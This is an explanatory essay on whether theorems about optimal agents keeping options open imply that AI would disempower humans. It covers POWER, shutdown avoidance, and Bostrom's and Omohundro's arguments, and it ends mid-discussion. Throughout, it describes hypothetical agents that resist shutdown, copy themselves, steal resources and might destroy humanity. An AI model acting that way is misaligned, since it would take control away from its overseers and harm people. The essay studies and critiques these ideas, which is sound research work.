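# Does instrumental option preservation in optimal agents imply that AI would disempower humans?

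## Options, goals and the argument for concern

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. The thesis has been central to debates about advanced artificial intelligence since about 2008, because a machine that resists shutdown and gathers resources could come into conflict with people even if nobody gave it a hostile goal.

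Much of the mathematical work on the subject concerns option preservation, which means choosing actions that leave more options reachable later. An option here is a course of events that an agent could bring about from its current state. Several theorems show that for most goals an agent might have, the best course of action keeps many options open, which usually includes staying switched on. People often cite these results to support the much larger claim that advanced AI would disempower humans, leaving them unable to shape their own future. Getting from the theorems to that claim requires several further assumptions, which are easier to see with a few tools from decision theory.

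### Agents, goals and rewards

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) describes artificial agents roughly as AI systems that have goals in the outside world and beliefs about it, and that act in whatever way they believe will best achieve those goals. Decision theorists represent an agent's final goal with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent ranks higher. Since most actions have uncertain results, the agent chooses between lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. An expected utility maximiser chooses the available lottery with the highest expected utility. For example, an even chance of an outcome worth 1 or an outcome worth 0 has an expected utility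 of 0.5, so the agent would trade it for a guaranteed outcome worth 0.6. Tarsney points out that expected utility maximisation is a substantive assumption about how an agent chooses its means, but that it doesn't limit what the agent wants.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from numerical rewards, usually work with a more specific model, the Markov decision process. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves its theorems in this setting. A Markov decision process has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to each state. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state.

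Suppose a cleaning robot starts at its dock. It can let itself be switched off, or it can roll into a corridor. From the corridor it can enter the workshop or the kitchen, and it then stays in that room forever. Off is a terminal state, meaning that every action taken there leaves the robot off. The robot therefore has three options at the dock (off forever, the workshop forever, or the kitchen forever), two in the corridor, and one once it is off.

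A reward function assigns 1 to each time step in the workshop, 0.5 to each step in the kitchen, and 0.6 to each step switched off, perhaps because the designers want to save electricity. The dock and the corridor earn nothing. Later rewards are discounted so that futures that never end have finite totals that can be compared. With a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, a reward one step away counts for γ times its face value, a reward two steps away for γ² times, and so on. An optimal policy collects the highest possible total of discounted reward.

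| Course of events from the dock | Formula | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off forever | 0.6 × γ/(1 − γ) | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| Corridor, then workshop forever | 1 × γ²/(1 − γ) | 8.1 | 0.5 |
| Corridor, then kitchen forever | 0.5 × γ²/(1 − γ) | 4.05 | 0.25 |

With the same goal, the robot heads for the workshop when γ is 0.9 but accepts shutdown when γ is 0.5. Walking down the corridor delays the reward by one step, and the lower γ discounts the delayed reward enough to make shutdown the better choice.

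Suppose each attempt to leave the dock has a one-in-five chance of tripping a fuse and switching the robot off. For the patient robot, leaving is then worth 0.8 × 8.1 + 0.2 × 5.4, or 7.56, which is still more than 5.4. But a different reward function can reverse the result. If being off earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the optimal policy is to be switched off at once, so not every goal favours staying on. Turner and colleagues study how the optimal choice varies across the whole range of possible reward functions. They measure an agent's position by its POWER, which is how well the agent could do from a given state, averaged over those functions.

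### What a free option is worth

Suppose a builder now cuts a door from the corridor into a third room, a studio, and changes nothing else. If the reward there is 0.3 per step, the patient robot ignores the studio and still collects 8.1. If the reward is 1.2, the robot goes there and collects 9.72. No reward in the studio could bring the total below 8.1, because the robot can still do what it would have done without the door.

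The value of a position to an expected utility maximiser is the expected utility of the best course of action available from it. That value is a maximum over a set, and adding a member to a set cannot lower its maximum. Gaining an option without any other change therefore cannot make such an agent worse off, whatever its goal.

The argument leaves the size of the benefit open, and it may well be zero. The benefit is positive only if there is some chance the agent will use the option, and that chance often comes from uncertainty. Suppose the robot earns 1 per step in whichever of two rooms is dirty and nothing in the other, and can see from the corridor which one is dirty. If each room is equally likely to be the dirty one, the expected total from the dock is 8.1 with both doors open and 4.05 with only one open. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) notes that,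 similarly, the value of information in the standard models is never negative, and is zero if the information will never affect a decision. He adds that these models rest on idealisations that often fail in the real world, such as the assumption that other agents cannot see into the agent's mind.

The argument relies heavily on the option costing nothing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow agrees that a cost-free ability is never a disadvantage, and observes that this is as true of cost-free birthday candles and a cost-free talent for dancing the Macarena as it is of power. Real options tend to have drawbacks. More options take longer to think about, and an agent can rationally want to choose from a short list that someone else has drawn up. An agent with many more options than its neighbours may also provoke resentment and competition, which can damage relationships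 it depends on.

Other disadvantages come from what the agent must do to keep the option, or from how other people see it. Bostrom points out that an agent may lose good deals if its partners cannot trust it to keep its side of a bargain, so it can gain by visibly giving up the option of cheating. He also mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there permanently, and then digests part of its own brain, since it has little further use for it. In the robot's case, keeping two rooms in reach meant a delay of one step, and at γ = 0.5 that was enough to make shutdown the better choice.

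### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's two theses

The argument about AI is older than the theorems. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include tendencies to improve themselves, protect their utility functions from modification, protect themselves, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

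Omohundro's standard example is a robot built to play chess. In a 2008 conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicted that unless its designers were very careful, the robot would resist being unplugged, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so shutdown is a very bad outcome by its own standards. He later condensed the point in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016).

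Omohundro also argued that such machines would be expected utility maximisers. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off by its own preferences. Other agents can exploit such inconsistencies. A machine able to rewrite itself would look for them and remove those that took little enough effort to fix, and this process would end in an agent that maximises expected utility. Bostrom is more cautious, because an agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs and saves the effort of correcting them.

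Bostrom split the case for concern into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that a high level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, so the thesis leaves open whether some goals are foolish or wicked in a deeper sense. He allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about what is possible in principle, and does not imply that engineers could easily give a machine whatever goal they liked.

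If a machine's goals could be almost anything, it might seem that nobody could predict its behaviour. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is meant to recover some predictability. Certain things would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, and from this he infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He names five:

- self-preservation, since an agent that still exists can go on working for its goal;
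- goal-content integrity, meaning that the agent keeps its present final goals;
- cognitive enhancement;
- technological perfection, meaning more efficient ways of turning inputs into whatever the agent values;
- resource acquisition.

Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Bostrom himself attaches conditions to every item on his list. An agent may not find it worthwhile to gather resources if doing so takes too much effort, and he says nobody yet fully understands how competition from equally powerful agents complicates the analysis. He also dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and people can have good instrumental reasons to do something, such as file a tax return, without having a drive to do it.

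Bostrom's list does not include keeping options open under that name, but Tarsney counts it among the other means that people have proposed as convergent. Tarsney suggests that many if not all of these means fall under the general heading of power. Self-preservation has the clearest connection to keeping options open, since the robot has three options at its dock and only one in the off state.

Arbital's article *Instrumental convergence* limits such claims to what holds for most goals by default. An agent that values a particular oak tree will not cut it down for timber, even if agents with many other goals would. The article also distinguishes a means that helps from the best means. A $20,000 plane ticket will get a traveller to San Francisco, but travellers are unlikely to buy it when the same trip is available for $400.

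To show how the two theses combine, Bostrom imagines an agent whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. The goal has nothing to do with people, but there is always another digit to calculate, and calculation takes matter and energy. Bostrom argues that in many situations such an agent would have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and, if it could, to eliminate threats to itself and its goal. Humans might be threats, and their bodies are made of matter it could use. The agent might cooperate with humans while that yielded the most digits, but it would stop at once if it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity.

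Even a modest goal might not remove the problem. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep gathering resources to recheck the count, as long as rechecking had no relevant downside and the agent had nothing better to do.

Bostrom repeated the pi example in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he combined the two theses with the suggestion that the first superintelligent machine might gain a decisive lead over everyone else. Gallow quotes the resulting claim, that "the default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe", but notes that the book contains no careful argument for it and that Bostrom hedges most of his claims there and marks them as speculative.

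### The inference in four steps

Put in terms of options, the route from the theorems to human disempowerment has four steps. (Joseph Carlsmith has published a longer argument of this kind, with six premises.)

1. Optimal agents tend to keep options open.
2. Real AI systems resemble those agents closely enough.
3. Keeping options open takes power from humans.
4. The agent would want those options enough to pay the cost of disempowering humanity.

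Step 1 is the mathematical part. It concerns agents that follow an optimal policy in a precisely described environment, and "tend to" refers to a count or a probability over possible goals. The orthogonality thesis is one reason people give for considering such a wide range of goals.

Step 2 extends the tendency to machines that people actually build and train. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply only to optimal policies in finite Markov decision processes, and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, though they expect the main conclusions to generalise. Developers also choose what to reward in training, so Tarsney lists a further premise in the usual argument, which is that before releasing a new agent, its makers will find it hard to be very confident that they have trained out an unwanted default tendency.

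The argument first involves other people at step 3. The cleaning robot can reach more rooms without anyone else losing access, but an agent that disables its own off switch takes away its operators' ability to switch it off. Turner and colleagues conjecture more generally that, with little discounting, optimal policies would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents in the environment.

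Step 4 concerns whether a takeover would be worth the effort and risk. Gallow distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might well help him achieve his ends, but he is not going to try to become one, because he does not value the money more than the time it would take, and he might fail anyway. An agent considering a takeover faces the same kind of calculation. For the machine that computes pi, the question is whether it expects more digits from attempting a takeover, given the effort and the chance of failure, than from carrying on alongside people.

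## Theorems that optimal policies tend to keep options open

The claim that optimal agents tend to keep options open rests mainly on theorems that Turner and colleagues presented in 2021 at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Early versions of their paper covered only reward functions in which each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. The published theorems cover any reward function by comparing it with its permutations, which assign the same rewards to different states.

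### Options as lists of visits

To compare sets of options, Turner and colleagues describe each option by its discounted visit distribution, a list of how much time the agent spends in each state when it follows a given policy. Later visits count for less, discounted at the same rate as rewards. If actions have random results, the list contains expected values.

Suppose the cleaning robot starts at its dock and γ is 0.9. If it accepts shutdown, its list has 1 for the dock and 9 for the off state, because 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ... = 9. If it goes down the corridor to the workshop and stays there, its list has 1 for the dock, 0.9 for the corridor and 8.1 for the workshop. Every list adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here, so a policy only determines how the agent divides a fixed total of discounted time among the states.

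A policy's total reward is the sum of each entry multiplied by the reward for that state. For the workshop that was 8.1 × 1, as before. Two policies with the same list therefore earn the same total under every reward function, so it makes sense to count them as one option. The agent's set of options at a state s, written F(s), is the set of all lists available from s.

Turner and colleagues call an option dominated if no reward function makes it the single best one. Suppose the robot could walk back and forth between the workshop and the kitchen. Alternating between them forever is a dominated option. If the workshop gives more reward, the robot does better by staying there, and likewise for the kitchen. Under the theorems, a position gains nothing from having extra options of this kind.

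### The definition of POWER

Written out exactly, the average over goals that Turner and colleagues call POWER is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s. E is the average over a probability distribution of reward functions, and the rewards must stay within fixed bounds so that this average exists.

The average of V\* is a rough measure of the ability to achieve many goals, but POWER adjusts it in two ways. First, it subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s at the start, because the agent can't affect that reward. Second, it multiplies the result by (1 − γ)/γ, because the totals otherwise grow without limit as γ approaches 1. The remaining time steps have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the multiplication turns the total into a weighted average of the reward per step.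 POWER is therefore on the same scale as the rewards, and can be read as the reward per step that an ideal agent would expect from the next step onwards.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. An agent that is off forever receives only the off state's reward, which is 1/2 on average, so the off state has a POWER of 1/2. Now take a state from which the agent can step directly into any of k end states, where it then stays forever. The agent picks the best of the k, so this state's POWER is the expected maximum of k uniform draws, which is k/(k + 1). This is because k random points cut the interval from 0 to 1 into k + 1 gaps of equal expected length, and k of these gaps lie below the highest point.

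An agent's POWER can depend on its patience. Turner's blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* explains an early version of the theory with a small game. The player can eat candy forever or wait, and a player who waits can then choose between a chocolate bar and hugging a friend. With γ near 0, only the next step matters, and the starting state has a POWER of 2/3, the expected maximum of two random rewards (candy and waiting). With γ near 1, the player in effect chooses among three end states, and POWER is 3/4. In the post's everyday example, one roommate gains short-term POWER by picking today's ice cream shop, while the other gains long-term POWER by deciding where they will both live next year.

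For a patient agent, large changes in POWER come from steps that are hard to undo. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. So entering a room barely changes the agent's POWER if it can walk straight back out, while being switched off permanently can change it a lot.

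Empowerment, an older measure than POWER, is the logarithm of the number of states an agent can reach in n steps in a simple deterministic world. Turner and colleagues object that the choice of n is arbitrary. In one of their small examples, empowerment depends on whether n is odd or even, so it does not converge as n grows. POWER avoids this problem by using the agent's own discount rate.

However, POWER assumes that the agent follows an optimal policy. Some policy would have a person buy the winning lottery ticket, but few people would say that this person has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where one state gives easy access to two end states. Another state gives access to three, but two of these can each be reached only by one action out of an astronomically large number. The second state has at least as much POWER for most goals, but an agent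 that learns by trial and error would in practice do better from the first. An appendix to the paper modifies the definition by replacing the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows about.

### What "most goals" means

POWER also depends on the distribution of goals used in the average. If the distribution puts all its weight on the goal of being off, no state has more POWER than the off state. So the claim that staying on gives an agent more POWER isn't true for every distribution.

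Turner and colleagues deal with this by counting permutations. They start with any reward function and reassign its rewards to the states in every possible way. They call the resulting set of reward functions the orbit of the original. A distribution over reward functions also has an orbit, made by applying each reassignment to the whole distribution.

State s has at least as much POWER as state s′ "for most" permutations if, for every distribution with bounded rewards, at least as many members of the distribution's orbit give s strictly more POWER as give s′ strictly more. Members that give the two states equal POWER don't count toward either total.

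This sense of "most" is weaker than the everyday one, since an even split satisfies it, but it has to hold within every orbit separately. A distribution can put all its weight on one reward function, so the result applies even when the agent's goal is known. If the rewards are drawn independently from one distribution, reassigning them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so the orbit has a single member and the inequality holds outright for that joint distribution.

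Each comparison involves only two states or two actions. For most goals in an orbit, a large room may be better than a small room, and for most, the small room may be better than shutdown, but the two majorities need not contain the same goals.

### More options at any discount rate

We still need to define when one set of options is larger than another. Counting the lists would not be enough, because lists can differ in how long the agent takes to get somewhere.

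Suppose a robot starts in an entrance hall between two wings of a building. Each wing has a landing, which leads to one room in the west wing and two in the east. The robot cannot leave a wing once it has entered, and it stays forever in the first room it enters. If we swap the labels of the two landings, and swap the label of the west room with that of one east room, the only western course of events becomes one of the two eastern ones, with the same number of discounted visits at each stage. The eastern options therefore contain a relabelled copy of the western option, plus one more.

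One set of options contains a copy of another if some relabelling of the states turns every option in the smaller set into an option in the larger one. The relabelling must swap states in pairs or leave them unchanged, so applying it twice restores the original labels.

The theorem about states applies when F(s) contains a copy of the options at s′, where the copy may leave out dominated options. In that case, at every discount rate γ from 0 to 1, s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most permutations of any distribution with bounded rewards. If s also has a non-dominated option outside the copy, the reverse statement is false for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, so at least one orbit has a strict majority in favour of s. In the example, the east landing has at least as much POWER as the west landing for most permutations. With independent uniform rewards, the east landing's POWER is 2/3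 and the west landing's is 1/2.

The theorem about actions compares two actions, a and a′, that an agent can take in the same state s. It requires that the options open to an agent that takes a contain a copy of the options open to an agent that takes a′. Each of its two conclusions then has a further condition:

- If the agent cannot get back to s after taking a′, then a leads to states with at least as much POWER on average, for most permutations of any distribution with bounded rewards.
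- If no other kind of action at s can lead to any of the states that a or a′ might lead to, then a is at least as likely to be optimal as a′, for most permutations of any distribution whatsoever.

Both conclusions hold at every discount rate. If *a* has an additional non-dominated option, the reverse statement is false for γ strictly between 0 and 1, as in the theorem about states.

The proof relies on pairing goals with each other. Take any goal R that makes west better than east, and let R′ be the goal after the swap. Then

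east under R′ ≥ west under R > east under R ≥ west under R′

where each term is the best total available in that wing. The first inequality holds because the eastern copy now earns what the western route used to earn, and the other east room might pay even more. The middle one is just the assumption that R favours west. The last one holds because west now earns what the eastern copy earned under R, and that cannot be more than the best eastern total under R. So R′ favours east. Different goals have different partners, which means that every orbit contains at least as many goals favouring east as goals favouring west. The pairing doesn't work in the other direction, since a goal that favours the spare east room may go on favouring east after the swap.

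The six states are the hall, two landings and three rooms. The six goals that give a reward of 1 to one state and 0 to all the others form a small orbit. The robot goes east if the reward is in the east landing or either east room, and west if it is in the west landing or the west room. If the reward is in the hall, the robot has no reason to prefer either wing. It therefore goes east for three goals and into the smaller west wing for two, with one tie. This narrow margin is the same for every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

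The same theorem has a benign application. Turner and colleagues suggest that, for most goals, a robot in a room with a vase would avoid breaking the vase immediately, because it can do things with an intact vase that it can't do with a broken one.

### Patient agents and shutdown

The result about shutdown needs a separate theorem. Suppose an agent can either switch itself off or enter a hub, from which it can go to any of three permanent states, A, B and C. Shutdown takes one step and reaching A, B or C takes two, so the list of visits for shutdown has two nonzero entries (the start and off), whereas a list that ends in A has three (the start, the hub and A). No relabelling can turn the first list into the second, so the theorem that covers every discount rate does not apply. It would apply if the agent could also wait in the hub forever, because the list for waiting there could be relabelled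 to match the list for shutdown exactly.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) restates the theorems in simplified form and applies the version that covers every discount rate to shutdown in one of the original paper's environments. That environment has the same mismatch, since reaching a place where the agent can stay takes one more step than shutting down. Turner and colleagues instead derive shutdown avoidance from a theorem about agents that maximise their average reward per step over an endless future, which they treat as the case γ = 1.

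For such an agent, only the share of time it spends in each state in the long run matters, so rewards along the way make no difference. In the hub example, an optimal policy can produce four long-run outcomes: staying off forever, or staying in A, B or C forever. In other environments, the agent can end up cycling through several states or moving between them at random.

The theorem compares two sets of long-run outcomes that the agent can reach, D and D′. It applies when D contains a relabelled copy of D′ and the outcomes in D and D′ share no states with the remaining non-dominated outcomes. Then, for most permutations of any distribution of goals, D is at least as likely as D′ to contain an optimal outcome. In the hub example, D consists of A, B and C, and D′ consists only of off.

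A corollary covers any single state in which the agent could stay forever. If the agent can reach at least one other such state, then for most permutations, ending up somewhere else is at least as likely to be optimal as ending up in the given state. If there are at least three such states in all, it is false that for most permutations, ending up in the given state is at least as likely to be optimal as ending up somewhere else.

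The corollary concerns where an agent ends up. A robot might well idle in the middle of a room for a while, and the corollary only implies that it tends not to stay there forever. But an agent can't leave a shutdown state, so to end up anywhere else it must avoid being shut down. Turner and colleagues therefore conclude that, in many environments where shutdown is possible, optimal policies for average reward tend to avoid it.

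The corollary also applies to the video game Pac-Man. If the player walks into a ghost, the game ends, but a player who turns away can still reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. For most permutations of any reward function over the game's states, it is therefore optimal not to die immediately, even though most of these reward functions look nothing like the real score.

### The hub example in numbers

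Four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four permanent states in the hub example in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. The off state gets the highest reward in 6 of the 24, because the other three rewards can be distributed among A, B and C in 3 × 2 × 1 ways. If γ is close enough to 1, shutdown is optimal in exactly those 6 cases, and the agent enters the hub in the other 18. Strictly speaking, an orbit also includes reassignments that involve the starting state and the hub. Six different rewards can be assigned to all six states in 720 ways, and off has the highest reward of the four permanent states in 180 of them, which is again a quarter.

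How close γ must be to 1 depends on the goal. Suppose A gives a reward of 1, off gives 0.9, and the hub and the other end states give nothing. Entering the hub means one step without reward, which is worthwhile only if γ is above 0.9. If off gives 0.99, γ must be above 0.99. No single value of γ is high enough for every goal.

If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, we can calculate the effect of patience exactly. After multiplying both totals by (1 − γ)/γ as before, the value of shutting down is the off state's reward. The value of going through the hub is (1 − γ) times the hub's reward plus γ times the highest reward among the three end states. This value averages (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, or 1/2 + γ/4. The off state's reward exceeds any given value x between 0 and 1 with probability 1 − x, so shutdown is optimal with probability 1 minus that average, or 1/2 − γ/4. This probability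 is 37.5 per cent at γ = 0.5 and 27.5 per cent at γ = 0.9, and it approaches 25 per cent as γ approaches 1.

The next table shows what happens if the hub leads to k end states instead of three. The hub's POWER is calculated for independent uniform rewards. The count of permutations requires only that the permanent states all have different rewards and that γ is close enough to 1.

| End states behind the hub (k) | Ways to assign the rewards | Ways that make shutdown optimal | Share | POWER of the hub |
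|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 24 | 6 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 9 | 3,628,800 | 362,880 | 1/10 | 9/10 |
| 99 | 100! | 99! | 1/100 | 99/100 |

The share of goals for which shutdown is optimal is 1/(k + 1), which falls towards zero as k grows. The hub's POWER rises towards 1, the highest possible reward, while the off state's stays at 1/2. Each additional end state adds less to the hub's POWER than the one before. Going from one to two adds 1/6, but going from nine to ten adds less than 0.01.

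*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* analyses a similar case in noughts and crosses. In one position, a single move continues the game, with five possible final boards still reachable, and every other move ends the game at once. For a patient player with uniformly distributed rewards over the final boards, the move that continues the game has a 50 per cent chance of being optimal, compared with 10 per cent for each other move.

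These fractions depend on the end states having different rewards. If they tie, rewards along the way can determine what is optimal at any γ below 1. Suppose the agent has to pass through two hubs, one after the other, before it reaches A, B or C, and consider the seven goals that give a reward of 0 in one state and 1 in all the others. If the 0 is in the off state, the agent should leave. If it is in either hub, the agent should switch itself off, because leaving would mean one step without reward. For the other four goals, the two options are equally good. So shutdown is strictly better for twice as many goals as leaving is, even though leaving gives access to three end states, and this is true however close γ is to 1. At γ = 1, the two options also tie for the goals with the 0 in a hub, and the theorem holds. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes smoothly as γ approaches 1, so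 an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so at discount rates near enough to 1. They leave the link between what is optimal at γ = 1 and what is optimal just below it to future work.

### From a majority to a large majority

The 2021 theorems guarantee only that at least as many goals favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. In the hub example, three times as many goals favour the larger set, but the paper leaves open whether a general result about the size of the majority can be proved.

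Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved a lower bound on how many times more goals favour the larger set than the smaller one. Suppose n different permutations each turn any goal favouring the smaller set into a goal favouring the larger set, and no two of them ever produce the same goal. Then every orbit contains at least n times as many goals favouring the larger set as the smaller one. In the hub example, one can swap off with A, B or C. Each of the 6 goals that favour shutdown therefore has three partners that favour the hub, which accounts for all 18.

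The paper illustrates this with a simplified Pac-Man game that has three outcomes: a ghost kills the player, or the player survives and gets either a cherry or an apple. If the values of the outcomes are 10, 5 and 0 in some order, death is best in two of the six possible orders and survival is best in the other four. The paper also extends the theorems to many kinds of agent that don't choose optimally.

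In *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, a post on the same result, Turner considers an agent with 2 possible end states if it dies and 51 if it lives. The larger set has room for 25 non-overlapping copies of the smaller one, so at least 25 of every 26 permutations make survival optimal. Turner conjectured that the true bound is slightly higher, at 51 out of 53. He extrapolates to the real world, where a surviving agent could do trillions of different things and a dead one almost nothing, and infers that nearly all permutations would favour survival.

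### More POWER is not always better

Optimal agents don't always head for the state with the most POWER. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* (TurnTrout, 2019; TurnTrout is Turner's username) gives a counterexample that Turner's coauthor Rohin Shah suggested. A student can go to college, which leads to two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third career and still allows the student to go to college afterwards. Trade school has more POWER because it keeps all three careers within reach. But if only the careers matter and each is equally likely to be the best one, then two times out of three the best career is one that college leads to, and the student should go straight there instead of going to trade school first.

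The published paper proves the general point with an environment of this type. One action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and the other to a state with POWER 2/3, but the first is optimal with probability only 1/3. The theorem about actions does not cover the student's choice, because the options after trade school do not contain a copy of the options after college. College is one step away from two careers, whereas trade school is one step from only one. The example ended Turner's hope of proving that agents always seek out the states with the most resources. The best action depends on where an agent starts, and a powerful position may be too far away to be worth reaching.

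Optimal agents don't hold on to their POWER forever. In the hub example, an agent in the hub has a POWER of 3/4 under uniform rewards, and this drops to 1/2 as soon as it enters A, B or C, because it has to give up the other two end states to collect the reward it wants. Turner compares this to earning money in order to spend it. The theorems apply to a choice between two branches, one of which leads to more options than the other, and they do not imply that an agent would keep adding to its options without end.

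### What the theorems leave out

The theorems assume a finite environment, an optimal policy, and an agent that always knows which state it is in. The environment must also contain the right symmetries. Turner and colleagues note that irregular randomness can make it hard for one set of outcomes to contain an exact copy of another, though they hope later work can handle sets that nearly match.

Even when the conditions hold, applying a theorem to a concrete action takes detailed knowledge of what the agent can do. For example, to get to most places on Earth quickly, a person would probably start by driving to the nearest airport, unless, as Turner points out, they had a private jet that could take off from anywhere.

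The theorems from reinforcement learning also restrict the agent's goals. Tarsney observes that they assume an agent that maximises a discounted sum of rewards, one for each time step. A robot may want to visit the kitchen before the workshop, but rewards assigned to rooms cannot express this goal about the order of events unless the description of each state also records where the robot has been. Tarsney instead uses finite decision trees, in which the agent's utility function can rank the final outcomes in any way.

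The theorems also don't predict what a particular agent will do. An agent whose goal is one of the 6 that favour shutdown will switch itself off, no matter how many permutations of that goal favour staying on. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so some members of an orbit may be much more likely than others to describe a real system. In 2023 Turner added a note to both blog posts, calling each "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", mainly because it gives an unrealistic picture of the role reward functions play in training.

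The theorems also model only one agent. When an example includes an opponent, as in noughts and crosses, the opponent follows a fixed policy that is part of the environment. It has no goals, and the theorems do not measure its options. The claim that patient agents would gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment" is therefore only a conjecture, and Thorstad notes that Turner and colleagues offer no extended argument for it.

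Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also separates proof from prediction. It proves conditions under which most goals favour keeping options open, and separately predicts that most goals would give a highly intelligent AI a reason to take over the world. The 2021 paper is more reserved. It states that its results do not prove that superintelligent agents would seek power, and that there is not yet a formal understanding of whether, when or why policies that seek POWER tend to disempower other agents.

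## What can be predicted about an agent whose goals are unknown

The theorems about optimal policies assume that an agent wants to maximise a sum of discounted rewards. Gallow and Tarsney both drop this assumption. Each considers an expected utility maximiser with unknown final goals, treats those goals as randomly drawn, and works out which of the agent's choices an outsider could still predict.

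### A random draw of desires

Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent machine would have desires and that, unless somebody designed those desires carefully, we should treat them as a random sample from all possible desires. He thinks it is fair to doubt both assumptions. Plenty of technology performs tasks without wanting anything, and training a machine for a task might make it more likely to want to do that task than to want any given alternative.

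A utility function D represents the agent's desires. It applies to possible worlds, meaning the ways that things might turn out as far as the agent knows, so the agent can care about anything that distinguishes one world from another, including the order of events. Gallow then makes three assumptions about our uncertainty over D:

- The expected value of D is the same for every world. Call it μ.
- For each world, D is as likely to exceed μ by a given amount as to fall short of it by that amount.
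- The values for different worlds are independent, so learning how much the agent likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much it likes the others.

The spread of possible values can differ from world to world. Independence is probably the hardest of these assumptions to accept, because an agent that highly values a world full of paperclips very likely also highly values the same world with one more paperclip. Someone who assumed independence would have to regard most of the goals that people discuss as very unlikely coincidences.

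How finely we describe the worlds also matters. Gallow adapts two terms from the statistician Leonard Savage. A decision is small-world if at least one world could result from more than one available act, and grand-world if none could, because the description of each world includes what the agent did. Suppose a robot can fetch a quart of milk directly, or upgrade its processor first and then fetch the milk. If we describe the worlds only by whether the milk arrives, this is a small-world decision. If we also include the upgrade and the delay, it is a grand-world decision, and the robot can care about both.

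Whether an act can ever be the best one can depend on how the decision is described. Suppose that for each world, some act is certain to bring it about, and that one uncertain act might bring about any of them. In the small-world version, no desires make the uncertain act better than all the others, because the agent can choose the act that guarantees its favourite world. In the grand-world version, an agent might enjoy not knowing what will happen, and so could prefer the uncertain act. Gallow proves that in any grand-world decision, each act is uniquely best under infinitely many possible desires.

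He thinks arguments about catastrophe should be set in grand worlds. A machine that calculates the digits of pi might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to turn people's atoms into something else, and a small-world description would rule out that preference from the start. Turner and colleagues begin with small worlds, by his classification.

### Two acts and many acts

Gallow calls an act convergent, in a weak sense, if an agent with random desires has a greater than 1/n chance of choosing it from n available acts.

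When an agent has only two available acts, neither passes this test. In any one-off decision, an agent with random desires is exactly as likely to prefer act A to act B as to prefer B to A, even if A is seizing a power station and B is watering a garden. A simple symmetry argument gives the idea behind Gallow's proof. For any set of desires, we can reflect every world's value through μ, so that a world worth μ + 3 becomes worth μ − 3. The reflected desires are just as likely as the originals, because the values are independent and distributed symmetrically around μ. The reflection also reverses every comparison between expected utilities, so each set of desires that favours A is matched by an equally likely set that favours B.

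With three or more acts, the two acts in any pair are still equally likely to be the better one, but some acts can be more likely than others to be the best of all. Suppose one act leads to a single world for certain, while each of two other acts leads to one of two worlds with equal probability, and all five worlds are different. If the values of the worlds are independent draws from the same normal distribution, the certain act is best with a probability of 36.6 per cent, and each uncertain act with a probability of 31.7 per cent. The expected utility of an uncertain act is an average of two values, which tends to be nearer the middle than a single value, so the certain act is more often the best of the three and also more often the worst, again with a probability of 36.6 per cent.

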